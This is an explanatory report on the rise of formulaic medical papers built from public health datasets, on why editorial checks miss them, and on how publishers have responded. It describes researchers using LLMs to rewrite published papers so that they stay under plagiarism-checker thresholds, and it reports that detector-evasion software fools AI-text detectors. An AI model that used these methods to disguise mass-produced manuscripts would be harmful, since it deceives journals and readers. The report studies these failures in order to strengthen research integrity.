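New data can lead to a legitimate rise in papers. This could plausibly explain the increases for the UK Biobank and for FinnGen, which began only in 2017 and has released its results in batches. It may also apply to TriNetX. *Mapping TriNetX-Based Real-World Evidence Publications by Clinical Domain and Study Purpose, 2018–2025* counted one original article in 2018 and 871 in 2025, and linked the growth to demand for large sets of health records that are ready to analyse. Many of the early, highly cited studies were about COVID-19, on which doctors needed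 answers quickly. More papers should follow as more hospitals buy licences. New data can't explain the 17-fold increase for CDC WONDER, though, because adding another year of death certificates wouldn't produce a rise that large.

The CDC WONDER papers show strong signs of mass production. Maupin and colleagues read 40 of them, chosen at random. All 40 used the same software and divided the population in the same way, and their limitations sections were nearly identical, even though their author lists were completely different. The average number of authors had risen from two to eight, and one paper had 31. A website and a free program do most of the analysis, so it is unclear what 31 people would contribute.

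These papers could come from paper mills that sell author slots. Maupin and colleagues also suggest training courses in which a senior researcher hands out a template and every participant gets a publication. Or the authors may have worked separately and asked the same chatbot to write about the same data, which could also produce nearly identical limitations sections. Spick and colleagues concede that they can't distinguish coordinated mass production from many individuals using LLMs, and Hemani and colleagues have the same difficulty with Mendelian randomization papers.

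Paper mills might also explain why the datasets took off in different years. Some publishers began to restrict papers on NHANES and similar data, and Maupin and colleagues think this may have pushed mills towards CDC WONDER in 2025. However, Spick and colleagues saw no obvious sign that anyone was abandoning the older datasets. The growth in CDC WONDER papers also came mainly from Pakistan, when it should have come from China if the same customers had moved over from NHANES. A mill could have found new customers, or the template could have spread among people who had never used NHANES.

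**Author fees** give some publishers a reason to accept weak papers, but the fees existed long before 2022, so they can't explain the timing by themselves. Kyle Siler of the University of Toronto found more LLM-associated language at young for-profit publishers than at their competitors, which is consistent with fees playing a role but doesn't show that they are the cause. There is also evidence against fees as the cause. *Frontiers in Endocrinology*, which charges authors, received 4 Mendelian randomization manuscripts in 2020 and 552 in 2023. By June 2024, it was rejecting more than 80% of them, according to *The proliferation of derivative and redundant studies in endocrinology* (Tobias, Samaras and colleagues, 2024). Two long-established publishers, Lippincott and Elsevier, published more than two-thirds of the CDC WONDER papers since 2023. Many of those were conference abstracts, for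 which authors often pay a registration fee that practically guarantees acceptance.

Promotion rules better explain who writes the papers. Hemani and colleagues describe especially strong pressure to publish in Chinese universities and hospitals. They note that only 9 Chinese organisations have signed DORA, a declaration against judging researchers by publication metrics, compared with 183 American and 289 British. They also warn against treating Chinese research as suspect, because careful researchers in China suffer most when readers dismiss their work along with the rest. At the European Journal of Epidemiology, Mendelian randomization studies rose from 8% to 22% of Chinese submissions between 2020 and 2024, but also from 6% to 18% of British submissions. Part of the increase in these papers from China is due to the country publishing more papers of every kind.

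Ivan Oransky, co-founder of Retraction Watch, considers the pressure to publish one of the root causes. He argues that if medical schools and universities don't want the literature to fill up with rubbish, they should stop encouraging people to publish so much (reported in 康 (2026), *AI生成「無意義研究」湧入醫學期刊 審稿挑戰嚴峻*).

American medical students face similar pressure. They compete for residencies, the hospital posts where graduates train as specialists, and programmes count research when choosing between applicants. An article on Doximity, a network for American doctors, reports that students who won neurosurgery posts in 2024 listed an average of 37 research items, such as papers and abstracts, while those who failed to get one averaged 31. The Sheriff of Sodium's *The Research Arms Race in Residency Selection* (2025), a commentary on medical training, complains that what students discover now matters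 less than whether PubMed lists it. Competition for residencies would explain why so much of the TriNetX work comes from medical schools. It may also explain part of the Pakistani growth, because many doctors trained in Pakistan apply for American residencies, and more than half of the American authors on CDC WONDER papers since 2023 have had a co-author in Pakistan.

Residency programmes also lost one of their main ways of ranking applicants when Step 1, a national licensing exam, stopped giving numerical scores in January 2022. In the following year, research output among new residents rose by nearly 20% in most specialties, according to the Doximity article. ChatGPT came out ten months after the exam changed, so American students got a stronger reason to produce papers and a faster way to write them in the same year. Publication counts don't show how much each contributed.

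## Why editorial checks let these papers through

Before the editor and reviewers read a manuscript, software usually checks it for copied text and, at some journals, for AI-written text or fake references. These checks mostly look for faults within a single manuscript, but the main fault of a formulaic paper often becomes visible only when someone compares it with similar papers.

### Plagiarism software

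A plagiarism checker compares a manuscript's wording with a large collection of published text and reports what percentage matches. This works well against an author who pastes in someone else's paragraphs. But the software does not compare findings, so two papers can report the same link in the same survey data, in different words, without triggering a warning.

Maupin and colleagues measured how often NHANES papers repeat each other. They searched PubMed for papers from January 2021 to July 2025 that mentioned the survey in the title or abstract, and matched the titles against a list of 217 predictors and 162 conditions, which gave 3,465 papers. They then inspected the titles and abstracts by hand and counted papers as redundant if they tested the same predictor against the same condition in the same national population, with only small differences in survey years, sex or age limits. For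 example, a study of cancer survivors did not count as a repeat of a study of all adults.

They found 411 redundant papers on 156 pairs of predictor and condition. Most pairs had two papers, but three pairs had six each. One of those three pairs links the oxidative balance score, which rates diet and lifestyle, to chronic kidney disease, and all six of its papers came out within a year. The number of redundant papers rose about 17-fold, from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled, from 2,535 to 5,182.

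At most 255 of the 411 papers repeated earlier work, because one paper in each set came first. The list also leaned towards predictors that the researchers had already seen in formulaic papers, so the redundant share (12% of the 3,465) doesn't apply to NHANES research in general. But matching titles would miss any repeat with an unusual title.

Some of these repeats should have been easy to catch. In 67 cases, a journal published a repeat of a pair it had already published. *Frontiers in Nutrition* did this 29 times and *Scientific Reports* 10 times. Maupin and colleagues found the repeats by matching titles, so a journal could probably have found most of its own the same way.

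Repeats in different journals are harder to catch. The researchers checked submission dates for three of the most repeated pairs and found that authors had often submitted their manuscripts at about the same time, so an editor who searched PubMed that week would have found nothing. Other authors submitted after a paper on the same pair had come out, and a search would have found it.

The rules also have a gap. The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance many journals follow, treats redundant publication as one group of authors sending overlapping work to several journals. Six papers with six different author lists don't fit that description. Maupin and colleagues argue that the listed authors may have bought authorship from the same source, and they see no other plausible explanation for the surge as a whole. That last claim seems too strong, since people working separately could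 ask the same chatbot for ideas, and the researchers concede that they can't distinguish paper mills from newcomers to a field.

Papers based on the Global Burden of Disease study can also be duplicates without copying any sentences. The *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* count a paper as a duplicate if it only rearranges figures that the study has already published. A plagiarism checker finds no match in such a paper because the authors reused numbers but wrote their own text.

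An LLM can remove the matching text even when an author starts from someone else's paper. To test this, Maupin and colleagues used LLMs to turn published papers on three heavily repeated pairs into three new manuscripts, and ran them through iThenticate, a leading plagiarism checker:

| Topic of the test manuscript | Overall similarity | Highest match with a single source |
|---|---|---|
| Life's Essential 8 (a heart-health score) and gum disease | 26% | 5% |
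| Body roundness index and infertility | 19% | 4% |
| Oxidative balance score and chronic kidney disease | 14% | 2% |

The publisher Springer Nature advises editors to give more weight to the match with each source than to the overall score, and says matches of 1% to 5% generally don't indicate plagiarism. By that standard, none of the three would have raised an automatic warning. A stricter limit might not help much, because honest NHANES papers also describe the survey in standard phrases.

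Each manuscript took about two hours to produce because the researchers had to correct the LLMs' mistakes. The test was small, with three manuscripts and one checker. The researchers did not submit the manuscripts to a journal, and they don't suggest that the manuscripts would get past a responsible editor or reviewer without more work.

Most formulaic papers may not need this much disguise, because if an author gives an LLM a table of new results and asks for a draft, there is no original paper for the software to find.

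### AI-text detectors

Some journals also screen for AI-written text. PNAS Nexus lists the detector Pangram among its tools, according to *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026). Such detectors are models trained on many human-written and AI-written texts, and they classify a new text by its wording alone.

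AI-text detectors flag honest language editing because an LLM may choose most of the words whether it polishes a doctor's rough draft or writes the whole abstract from a table of results. Both texts can therefore get the same score.

In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had an LLM polish 642 published abstracts from four non-medical fields, then ran them through AI detectors. Pangram flagged 64% of the polished abstracts from 2013–2015 and 80% of those from 2023–2025. GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. The LLM had instructions to improve the prose and change at least something, so authors who only have it correct their grammar would probably be flagged less often.

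Jessica (2026), in a statistics blog post titled *The 2026 Pangram social justice misinformation wars*, objects to calling these results errors because Pangram is meant to detect who put the words together, and the LLM largely did that in a polished abstract. This is a fair defence of the software, but it also means that a journal can learn very little from a flag about whether the research is good.

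A detector can wrongly flag human-written text or miss AI-written text. Karr and colleagues tested for both errors, using the untouched abstracts from 2013–2015 and new abstracts that the LLM wrote from the full articles. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) used 200 human-written and 200 AI-written texts of several kinds, including research abstracts. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 LLM versions rewrite abstracts that the journal PNAS had published before ChatGPT, then ran Pangram on 400 rewrites from each version and 5,000 human-written abstracts.

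| Test | Detector | Human-written texts flagged | AI-written texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Sources?* | Pangram and GPTZero | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Karr and colleagues | Pangram | 0 of 306 | about 3% |
| Karr and colleagues | GPTZero | 0 of 306 | 15–16% |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | Pangram | 1 of 5,000 | 6.5–79.8%, depending on the LLM |

The leading commercial detectors very rarely flag text written without AI, but they can miss a lot of AI text. In the test by Nakajima and Mizuno, Pangram missed 45% of the rewritten abstracts in the health sciences, more than in any other field.

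The misses vary so much partly because each generation of LLMs tends to use different words. Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own detectors. One kind, trained only on a company's earlier models, caught more than 99% of the rewrites by one model but only 3.8% of those by the next. Running a separate detector for each of the 23 versions caught nearly all the rewrites, but it also flagged about 12% of human-written abstracts. To keep up with new LLMs, a journal therefore has to retest its detector repeatedly and may have to accept more false accusations.

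Pangram has since replaced the version used in these tests. According to Jessica, the company's own audit of a newer version, released in October 2026, found no false positives in 15,420 documents by students writing in English as a second language.

Free detectors can be far worse. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 publicly available ones on manuscripts that non-native English speakers had written before ChatGPT. The share wrongly flagged ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the detector. The researchers also had a version of each manuscript that a professional human editor had corrected. Editing cut one detector's false positives from 17% to 8% and raised another's from 20% to 27%, although the authors and the content were the same. (The editing company Wordvice supplied the manuscripts and employs one of the researchers.)

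Error rates also depend on how the user treats uncertain verdicts. GPTZero can label a text "mixed" or give a verdict with low confidence, and *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that counting all such verdicts as AI use raised the tool's false positives about tenfold. Software sold to disguise AI text evaded both detectors almost completely in tests by Karr and colleagues, so people who set out to hide their AI use may be the least likely to get caught.

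Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would filter out formulaic papers poorly, because most of the papers it flagged would be ordinary research that an LLM helped to write. Jessica wants machine-learning conferences to desk-reject papers that Pangram flags as mostly AI-written, arguing that authors who don't write their own papers have little claim on reviewers' time. In medicine, that rule would reject papers by many clinicians who did the research themselves and needed help with English.

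### Reference checks

References are easier to check than writing style, because a cited paper either exists or it doesn't. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University became interested in invented references after an AI tool added one to a commentary he was writing. He missed it when he checked his references, but the journal's editor spotted it, he told the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily (*AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, 2026).

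Topaz and his colleagues then carried out the audit that produced the "one in 277" figure, which The Lancet published in May 2026. The audit covered 2,471,758 open-access papers from January 2023 to 18 February 2026, according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026). These papers had about 125.6 million references, of which 97.1 million had a PubMed identifier, a number that identifies a single record.

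CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes software that compared the details in each reference with the record its identifier pointed to. If the two didn't match, and further filters found no innocent reason such as a shortened title, the software searched for the reference in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The team classed a reference as fabricated if none of the four had it, and as an ordinary error if the paper existed but the identifier was wrong.

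The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. (Retraction Watch gives the first number as 4,406, apparently a misprint.) Reports of the audit use two measures that are easy to confuse:

| Measure | 2023 | Early 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with at least one fabricated reference | 1 in 2,828 | 1 in 277 | about 10-fold |
| Fabricated references per 10,000 papers | about 4 | about 57 | more than 12-fold |

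The second measure gives a higher number because some papers contain several fabricated references. One in 277 is about 36 papers per 10,000, so the affected papers in early 2026 averaged 1.6 fabricated references. In the whole audit, 91% of affected papers had only one or two. The worst example, a paper on urinary surgery, had 18 fabricated references among the 30 that the team could check.

The team validated the method on 500 records and estimated its precision at 91%. If that rate holds for the full set, roughly 360 of the 4,046 references it called fabricated were not. Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews, told Retraction Watch that the letter left out considerable detail about the methods.

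The validation did not measure how many fabricated references the software missed. The audit left out about 28 million references that had no PubMed identifier, and many fabricated ones are probably among them. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so the software could catch a reference to it only if the reference carried another paper's identifier.

Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers by the time of the audit, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026). Only about 45 had received a correction, retraction or other response. The figure is slightly unfair to publishers because some of the papers had been out for just a few weeks, but most were older.

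The audit can't show what caused the increase. Topaz and colleagues point to the timing of the steepest rise, which began in mid-2024, but they also mention paper mills and changes in which journals the archive includes. In 2025, for instance, one pair of authors appeared on 11 papers in a single surgical journal, with 15 fabricated references on subjects as different as gene editing and gut bacteria.

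Their argument from timing is imprecise. They note that LLMs became widely available in late 2022 and 2023, and that papers take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication. Counting from ChatGPT's release, that would put the first wave in the spring or summer of 2023, a year too early. The gradual spread of LLM use fits better, because far more papers showed signs of it in 2024 than in 2023. Topaz thinks that many of the papers with one or two fakes are honest mistakes by authors who didn't check what an AI tool gave them.

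Journals could stop most of these references with software, but few seem to have relied on it so far. In May 2026, PLOS told Retraction Watch that it was still "exploring options" for screening references across its journals. Taylor & Francis said it sends manuscripts with suspicious references back to their authors, and usually rejects them if more than a small proportion of the references are fake.

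Reviewers can't be expected to check every reference, as Topaz said in ThePrint's *1 in every 277 biomedical papers worldwide has a fake citation* (2026). The papers in the audit averaged about 51 references. At two minutes each, checking them all would add about an hour and 40 minutes to a review.

An author can give a formulaic paper perfect references just by using a tool that searches the literature or by looking up each item before submitting. Elisabeth Bik, a research integrity consultant, told MedPage Today that invented references used to expose AI-generated studies, but that newer studies can look free of errors, according to 康.

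Looking up references in a database also can't show whether they support the sentences that cite them. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate or biased citations are the bigger problem and that nobody is close to being able to detect them.

### The editor's first reading

The editor is the first person who can ask whether a study was worth doing. To answer that properly, an editor has to know the field or search the literature, and editors have more and more manuscripts to get through. Hansen (2026), in *The Pressure Point*, reports that ScholarOne, a system journals use to handle submissions, received 3.86 million submissions in 2025, 7% more than the year before. In the first quarter of 2026, submissions were 33% higher than a year earlier.

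Editors now desk-reject 2.49 manuscripts for every one they accept, up from 1.69 in 2022. For every 1,000 papers that get published, they turn away 2,490 without review, instead of 1,690. So editors are stopping more papers than before, although these figures cover every field and don't show how many of the rejected manuscripts were formulaic. (Silverchair, the company that published the figures, sells ScholarOne to publishers, so it has an interest in describing the system as overloaded.)

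Editors have also lost bad writing as a useful hint that the research might be careless, though the hint was unfair to authors working in a second language. Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, said in Marketplace's *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026) that AI gives articles a gloss that makes them sound better, but the argument underneath falls short. An editor has to read further into such a paper to find out that it contributes little.

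Some journals have too few reviewers for the papers that get past the editor. Turner (2026), in *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers*, reproduces a letter from a journal that rejected a bioinformatics paper without review because its "current reviewing capacity has not been able to keep pace" with submissions. Turner had reviewed 13 manuscripts for a single journal in the previous six months and was turning down more requests than ever. This is one author's experience, but it shows how a flood of manuscripts can harm people who did not contribute to it.

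Stricter editors at one journal may only send a formulaic paper to another. If every journal independently stops 80% of such manuscripts, an author willing to try five journals has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting the paper published.

### Peer review

Reviewers usually know the subject better than the editor and spend longer on each paper. But a journal sends them one manuscript, and a formulaic manuscript can be competent. If each of the six papers on the oxidative balance score and kidney disease had two reviewers, up to 12 people judged the same finding, and each may have seen it only once. They would have found a respected survey, thousands of participants, a standard regression that adjusts for the usual variables, and a significant result, so a reviewer could have had good reasons to recommend the paper.

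The manuscript omits information that would change the reviewer's judgment, namely the five similar manuscripts at other journals and the other predictors the authors tried before this one worked. The shared wording of the CDC WONDER papers became obvious only when researchers read 40 of them side by side.

Some of this information stays on the authors' computers. In the Carnegie Mellon experiment, even the AI model that looked for flaws did no better than chance without the logs and code.

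A reviewer could find many repeats by spending a few minutes searching PubMed for earlier papers on the same pair. But repeating a study is normally good science, so finding an earlier paper doesn't settle whether to publish the new one. If a second team finds the same link in a different group of people, the link becomes more believable. Two NHANES papers on the same pair, however, mostly use the same people. A study of 2007–2014 and another of 2009–2018 share three survey cycles, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than it appears. The reviewer has to notice the overlap and then decide whether the extra years justify another paper.

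Requests for changes also used to be a modest deterrent, since a weak author might give up when given a long list of them. LLMs have made revision much easier. In the Chronicle of Higher Education's *AI Is Ruining Scholarship* (2026), editors describe authors completing rounds of revisions in a single evening. Those editors work in applied linguistics and writing studies, where submissions to some journals have doubled or tripled in a year, but a formulaic medical paper should be at least as easy to revise. If a reviewer asks the author to adjust for another variable or analyze women separately, the author can change a line of code and have an LLM rewrite the text.

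Formulaic papers also take up the time reviewers would need to examine them more closely. At two reviewers each, the 411 redundant papers required more than 800 reviews, not counting those for journals that had already rejected them.

Staff at the journals that receive many papers from a series have the best chance of noticing it. Maupin and colleagues found the redundant papers in 112 journals, but five of those journals published 44% of them. But a large journal may divide its manuscripts among hundreds of part-time editors, so two papers on the same pair can easily go to editors who never discuss them with each other.

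## How publishers responded, and the dispute over open data

Since July 2025, several publishers have introduced rules for studies that reuse publicly available health data. At least one journal now refuses a whole category of paper. More often, publishers ask authors for additions such as a declaration or a better-justified research question, and an editor decides whether these are good enough.

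### The new rules

The editors of the *Journal of Global Health* had seen a rise in submissions based on public datasets, mostly the UK Biobank, NHANES and the Global Burden of Disease study. Since late 2023, they had asked every author to declare that the manuscript did not come from a paper mill, but a paper mill could easily make the same declaration falsely. On 1 July 2025, they published five further requirements as the *Journal of Global Health’s Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* (GRABDROP). Authors must respond to the requirements in a table and add a short section on the guidelines between the introduction and the methods.

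| What authors must declare | What it should prevent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every paper by each co-author in the past three years that reanalysed a large data repository | Paper mills and unearned authorship | Customers who buy only one paper |
| What makes the study original | Republished results | New but pointless pairs of variables |
| Earlier papers on similar questions in the same dataset | Repeats of other groups' work | Manuscripts still under review elsewhere |
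| How they dealt with multiple testing | False positives | Tests the authors don't mention |
| How far AI chatbots contributed, and to which parts | Improper use of AI | Use the authors don't admit |

The list of recent papers is probably the most useful of the five, because an editor can check it on PubMed. If it shows that a surgeon has published 30 NHANES papers in three years, on subjects as different as gum disease and infertility, the editor has reason to ask for an explanation.

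The answer on multiple testing is much harder to check. Under the strict Bonferroni correction, an author who ran 140 versions of an analysis should count only p-values below 0.05 / 140, or about 0.0004, as significant. If the author reports only one version, the limit stays at 0.05, and an editor has no way to see the other 139. The journal's editors accept that the declarations work only if authors are honest, and they assume honesty unless they have evidence otherwise. A false declaration should at least make it easier to act against a paper later.

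PLOS, a non-profit publisher, announced in September 2025 that it had updated its standards for research using public health and social science databases. According to PLOS, its staff and academic editors now make sure that all such submissions meet common standards for the research question and the age of the dataset. The announcement includes no age cut-off. PLOS named data dredging and "salami slicing" (splitting closely related results into separate papers) as particular concerns. Under an older rule, researchers submitting observational studies should also include a STROBE checklist, a standard list of what such studies need to report.

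Frontiers, which publishes *Frontiers in Nutrition*, announced its own policy change the same month. According to *Les éditeurs sévissent face aux réutilisations inappropriées de bases de données publiques* (2025), a note from the Institut Pasteur, a French research institute, the two policies result in the automatic rejection of most papers that use these databases. Maupin and colleagues also write that some publishers no longer accept such papers.

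The publishers' own texts are milder. PLOS says that editors judge the manuscripts and that rigorous studies of this kind are important. Frontiers' general criteria, in *Principles of peer review*, have no separate rule for public datasets, but some of the listed reasons for rejection would cover many formulaic papers, such as the lack of a valid research question or the duplication of earlier work. An editor or reviewer still has to decide whether those reasons apply to a particular manuscript, and its authors can appeal. Frontiers reportedly also asks for new validation or additional data when a study relies on open datasets, which is demanding but still allows such studies.

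Retraction Watch reported in 2025 that a journal had stopped accepting drug-safety studies based on the FDA's database of suspected side effects. An outright ban saves editors the most time, but it also excludes the occasional valuable study, like the one that pointed to a link between pioglitazone and bladder cancer. If a journal asked for more evidence instead, researchers with such a study could still argue their case.

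In practice, the difference between having a ban and not having one can be small. The journal that Ide and Nakayama discuss has no ban, yet only about 6% of such manuscripts get through.

Frontiers has published figures on rejections in general. In *2025 in review*, the company's chief executive reports that its research integrity team filters out about 35% of submissions before an editor sees them (Markram, 2025). The overall rejection rate rose only slightly, from 56% in 2023 to 58% in December 2025, when it was over 80% in some journals or regions.

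The company's overall rejection rate is a poor measure of what happened to formulaic papers, so it doesn't show that the new policy failed. If papers on open datasets were 3% of submissions and their rejection rate rose from 56% to 96%, the overall rate would rise by only 1.2 percentage points.

The counts of published papers can't yet show whether the rules have had an effect either. Spick and colleagues' counts end in 2025, and authors submitted most of that year's papers before the rules existed.

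### Which papers the rules can stop

An age limit on datasets would mainly affect NHANES papers. The most common range of years in the Suchak collection ended in 2018, so the newest data in many of those papers were four to six years old on publication. CDC WONDER and the FDA's side-effect reports constantly get new data, so papers using either could easily meet the limit. A good study may also need old data, for example to find out what happened to people decades after a measurement.

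The standard for the research question applies to every template, but editors must use judgment to apply it, and they often disagree about whether a study is original, even within one journal. An LLM can also write a plausible reason for studying almost any pair of variables, which may convince an editor who isn't a specialist.

A STROBE checklist shows whether authors reported what they did, but it doesn't assess whether the study was worth doing. An author can fill one in truthfully for a formulaic paper, or have an LLM fill it in.

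PLOS Medicine's *Submission Guidelines* include a more useful requirement, that authors must distinguish the analyses they planned in advance from exploratory ones, including those of subgroups. An author who tried several age groups and found a link only in women over 60 would have to call that result exploratory. If everyone complied, readers would know how much weight to give each finding. But unless the author filed a dated plan before starting, the editor usually has only the author's word for which analyses were planned.

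The National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), which runs NHANES, also issued guidance in January 2026 in response to concerns about low-quality papers. The guidance lists technical points that editors and reviewers should check (NCHS, 2026).

Authors can misread survey data if they don't know who was asked each question. Suppose a survey asks about insulin only if a person has diabetes. Of 1,000 participants, 100 have diabetes and 30 take insulin. Insulin use is therefore 30% among people with diabetes and 3% among all participants, and an author who doesn't know that the other 900 were never asked can easily confuse the two.

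Another check is whether the analysis accounts for how the survey recruits people. NHANES recruits within selected areas instead of choosing people at random from the whole country, and neighbours tend to resemble each other. A thousand participants therefore provide less information than a thousand people chosen independently. In a made-up example, an analyst ignores this and gets an estimate 2.5 times its standard error, with a p-value of 0.012. If the true standard error is 1.41 times larger, the ratio falls to 1.77 and the p-value rises to 0.077, so the finding is no longer significant.

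Checks like these could catch many careless papers, but they won't catch a formulaic paper that analyzes the survey data correctly, and current LLMs can write the code for that analysis. NCHS notes that its advice doesn't cover broader matters, such as whether the research question fills a gap in knowledge.

Validation in new data is a stronger test, at least against chance findings. If authors had to find the same link, in the same direction, in an independent survey, only about 2.5% of chance findings would pass. 700 unrelated variables could produce roughly 12,200 chance findings, and about 300 of them would remain.

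Validation in a second dataset does much less against links that are real but misleading. If smoking explains the link between cadmium and depression in the United States, it will probably produce the same link in South Korea, and the second survey will seem to confirm the first. A second snapshot survey also cannot show which condition came first. A journal that asks for validation therefore still needs someone who can judge whether the second dataset tests the right thing.

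Disclosure of AI use is a weaker safeguard. Under Frontiers' *Guidelines for authors*, anyone who uses generative AI to write or edit a manuscript must give the tool's name, version, model and source. The publisher also encourages authors to upload their prompts and the AI's output. A prompt that asks for pairs of variables nobody has published, for example, could show where the research question came from. But uploading is voluntary, and authors with something to hide are less likely to do it.

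If a rule covers only NHANES, a rejected author can apply the same template to CHARLS, the Chinese survey. A rule against a type of study, such as any single-factor analysis of a survey, would apply whichever dataset the author used. PLOS's standards are better designed in this respect than a ban on one database, because they cover public health databases in general. But an author rejected under one publisher's rule can still submit the paper to another publisher.

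Some platforms have started to restrict submissions by person instead of by dataset. *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?* (Jones, 2026) describes how arXiv, the largest server for papers not yet peer reviewed, decided to cap how much an individual can submit. A cap suits a site that can track all of its users' submissions. But a medical journal may receive only some of an author's manuscripts, so an author could stay under the limit at 20 journals at once. A paper mill could also avoid the cap by putting its papers under many customers' names.

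### What stricter rules cost

Public datasets are especially valuable to researchers with little money. A doctor in a poorer country can study thousands of NHANES participants with a laptop and free software. Collecting the same data through a new survey would cost far more than most hospitals could afford. The *Journal of Global Health*'s editors describe these doctors and scientists as the first generation in such countries able to work freely with such expensive data. They hope the opportunity will persuade promising researchers to stay in their own countries.

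Requests for validation may be hardest for these researchers to meet. A well-funded team can test a finding in its own patients or laboratory. A researcher who has only public data may be able to use a second public survey, but only if it includes the same measurements. A paper mill with paying customers could fund validation more easily than an honest doctor without a grant.

The GRABDROP declarations require little beyond time, which is a good reason to try them before something harsher. The guidelines also warn editors not to reject papers unfairly because of stereotypes about a country. Frontiers rejects over 80% of submissions from some regions. That could reflect the quality of the work its journals receive from there, but the rate alone can't show whether editors treat equally good manuscripts alike.

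The same editors see a drawback to relying on rich countries' data. If young researchers can build careers on American or British datasets, they have less reason to collect data on the health problems around them, and findings about Americans may not apply to their own patients. The editors want more investment in open datasets run by local experts. Making NHANES papers harder to publish won't fund these datasets, so researchers could lose an easy source of data without gaining a better one.

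Publishers that charge authors for accepted papers, as Frontiers does, also lose income when they reject papers they could have accepted. At a hypothetical fee of $2,000 per paper, 1,000 such rejections would mean $2 million in lost fees. Frontiers now presents a high rejection rate as a sign of quality, though about a decade ago it argued that much lower rates, anything above 30%, were unreasonable and did not serve researchers well.

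The company has reasons to reject worthless papers. Early rejection saves the work of finding reviewers, and a publisher known for such papers may lose the authors it most wants. In the message, Markram also stresses how often other researchers cite the company's journals, and papers that nobody needs could lower that figure over time. These benefits come slowly and are hard to measure, while the company receives its fee within weeks of acceptance.

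Publishers have an incentive to be strict, but a stronger one to accept papers, especially if they have little reputation to lose. Outsiders could judge enforcement much better if publishers reported how many dataset papers they receive and accept each year.

### Controlled access or open data

Publishers see a paper only after someone has done the analysis. Some researchers would rather act earlier, when people obtain the data.

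In their essay on safeguarding open science, Maupin and colleagues argue that scientists made data public partly so that others could catch fraud, but a clean, free dataset also gives an AI system what it needs to produce a new paper. The older arrangement relied on trust, which worked reasonably well while each paper took weeks of effort. Now a careless author with an LLM can publish more than a careful one. Once a dataset gets a bad reputation, honest researchers who use it also find it harder to publish.

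They consider heavily restricted access unfair because a few groups could monopolise the data and favour their own views. They prefer the UK Biobank's approach, with its published research questions and application numbers.

The number lets a reader compare the paper with the plan. If an applicant registers a study of vitamin D and depression in all adults from 2005 to 2018, but the paper reports a link only in women over 60 from 2011 to 2014, anyone can see that the question changed. An author using NHANES data could make the same change and leave no record of it.

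To see how well this works, the researchers audited 321 UK Biobank papers from 2021 to 2025, on topics where formulaic papers were already common. About 7% (some 22 papers) did not seem to have a valid application number. In 25% (about 80 papers), the research question differed substantially from the registered one. That share rose from 12% in 2021 to 28% in 2025.

The sample was deliberately chosen to overrepresent suspicious topics, so these percentages don't apply to UK Biobank research as a whole. Some of the changes may also have been legitimate, because the Biobank can approve new aims after the original application and doesn't publish those approvals. Maupin and colleagues want it to publish them. They also suggest cancelling applications whose users depart too far from their plan, and they want journals to check that authors obtained their data properly.

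The audit supports both sides. Registration made it possible to find the 80 papers, and nobody could run the same audit on NHANES. But journals published all 80, so a public plan achieves little if no editor reads it. A vague plan also achieves little, because an application to study "risk factors for depression" would cover all 28 depression papers in the Suchak collection.

The growth figures also suggest that controlling access to data through application forms and fees doesn't by itself stop mass production of papers. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of papers using the UK Biobank grew almost as fast as the number using NHANES, and the number using TriNetX, which charges for access, grew much faster than either. The comparison is imperfect because the UK Biobank released new data and many of its summary results are open.

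Access to NHANES would be harder to control than access to a new dataset, because anyone may already have a copy of the old files. For the same reason, registering a plan today wouldn't prove that its author hasn't looked at the results. Registration would work better for future survey cycles, if the agency required an application for access from the start.

In its January guidance, NCHS committed to keeping its data public and cited a 2018 law that requires federal agencies to make their data available by default. It also said that analysts and publishers are responsible for the scientific integrity of any analysis of the released data. Publishers could fairly reply that the agency supplies the data, though the agency could point out that publishers decide which papers to accept.

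Lumbard and Routledge (2025), two editors at PLOS Medicine, argue in *Open science and transparency are our strongest tools* that data are harder to invent when researchers must share them. Other people can check the data for impossible values or patterns too neat to be real, and journals can investigate a suspicion without relying on the authors' cooperation. A statement that data are "available on request" can be a warning sign, particularly if the sample is implausibly large or the methods are vague.

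Their journal has required authors since 2014 to publish the data needed to replicate their findings. If the law or patients' privacy prevents this, authors must explain why and say how others can apply for access. Lumbard and Routledge accept that open data will not solve every problem, but they think it makes fraud easier to detect early.

The research on formulaic papers offers some support for this view. Suchak and colleagues could compare the years that authors used with the years available because the survey's contents are public. Patel and colleagues could build their atlas, which puts thousands of single associations in context, because they had the same access to the data as people who publish such associations one at a time. If access required a slow or expensive application, fewer outsiders could do such checks.

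Open-data rules also need enforcing, because unchecked rules are unlikely to deter paper mills. Times Higher Education's *Tackle ‘weak’ enforcement of data sharing rules, journals told* quotes David Moher of the University of Toronto, who helped to study the subject, as saying that journals publish very little about how they monitor or enforce data sharing.

But the bigger limitation is that Lumbard and Routledge are mainly concerned with invented or hidden data. The data behind an NHANES paper are already public, and readers can't tell from them how many analyses the authors tried.

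The two sides therefore disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Maupin and colleagues agree that openness protects against fabrication, and they cite Lumbard and Routledge. The case for openness is stronger for invented data, while for formulaic papers a record of the research question is more useful than another copy of the data. Collecting that record doesn't necessarily require a committee or a fee.

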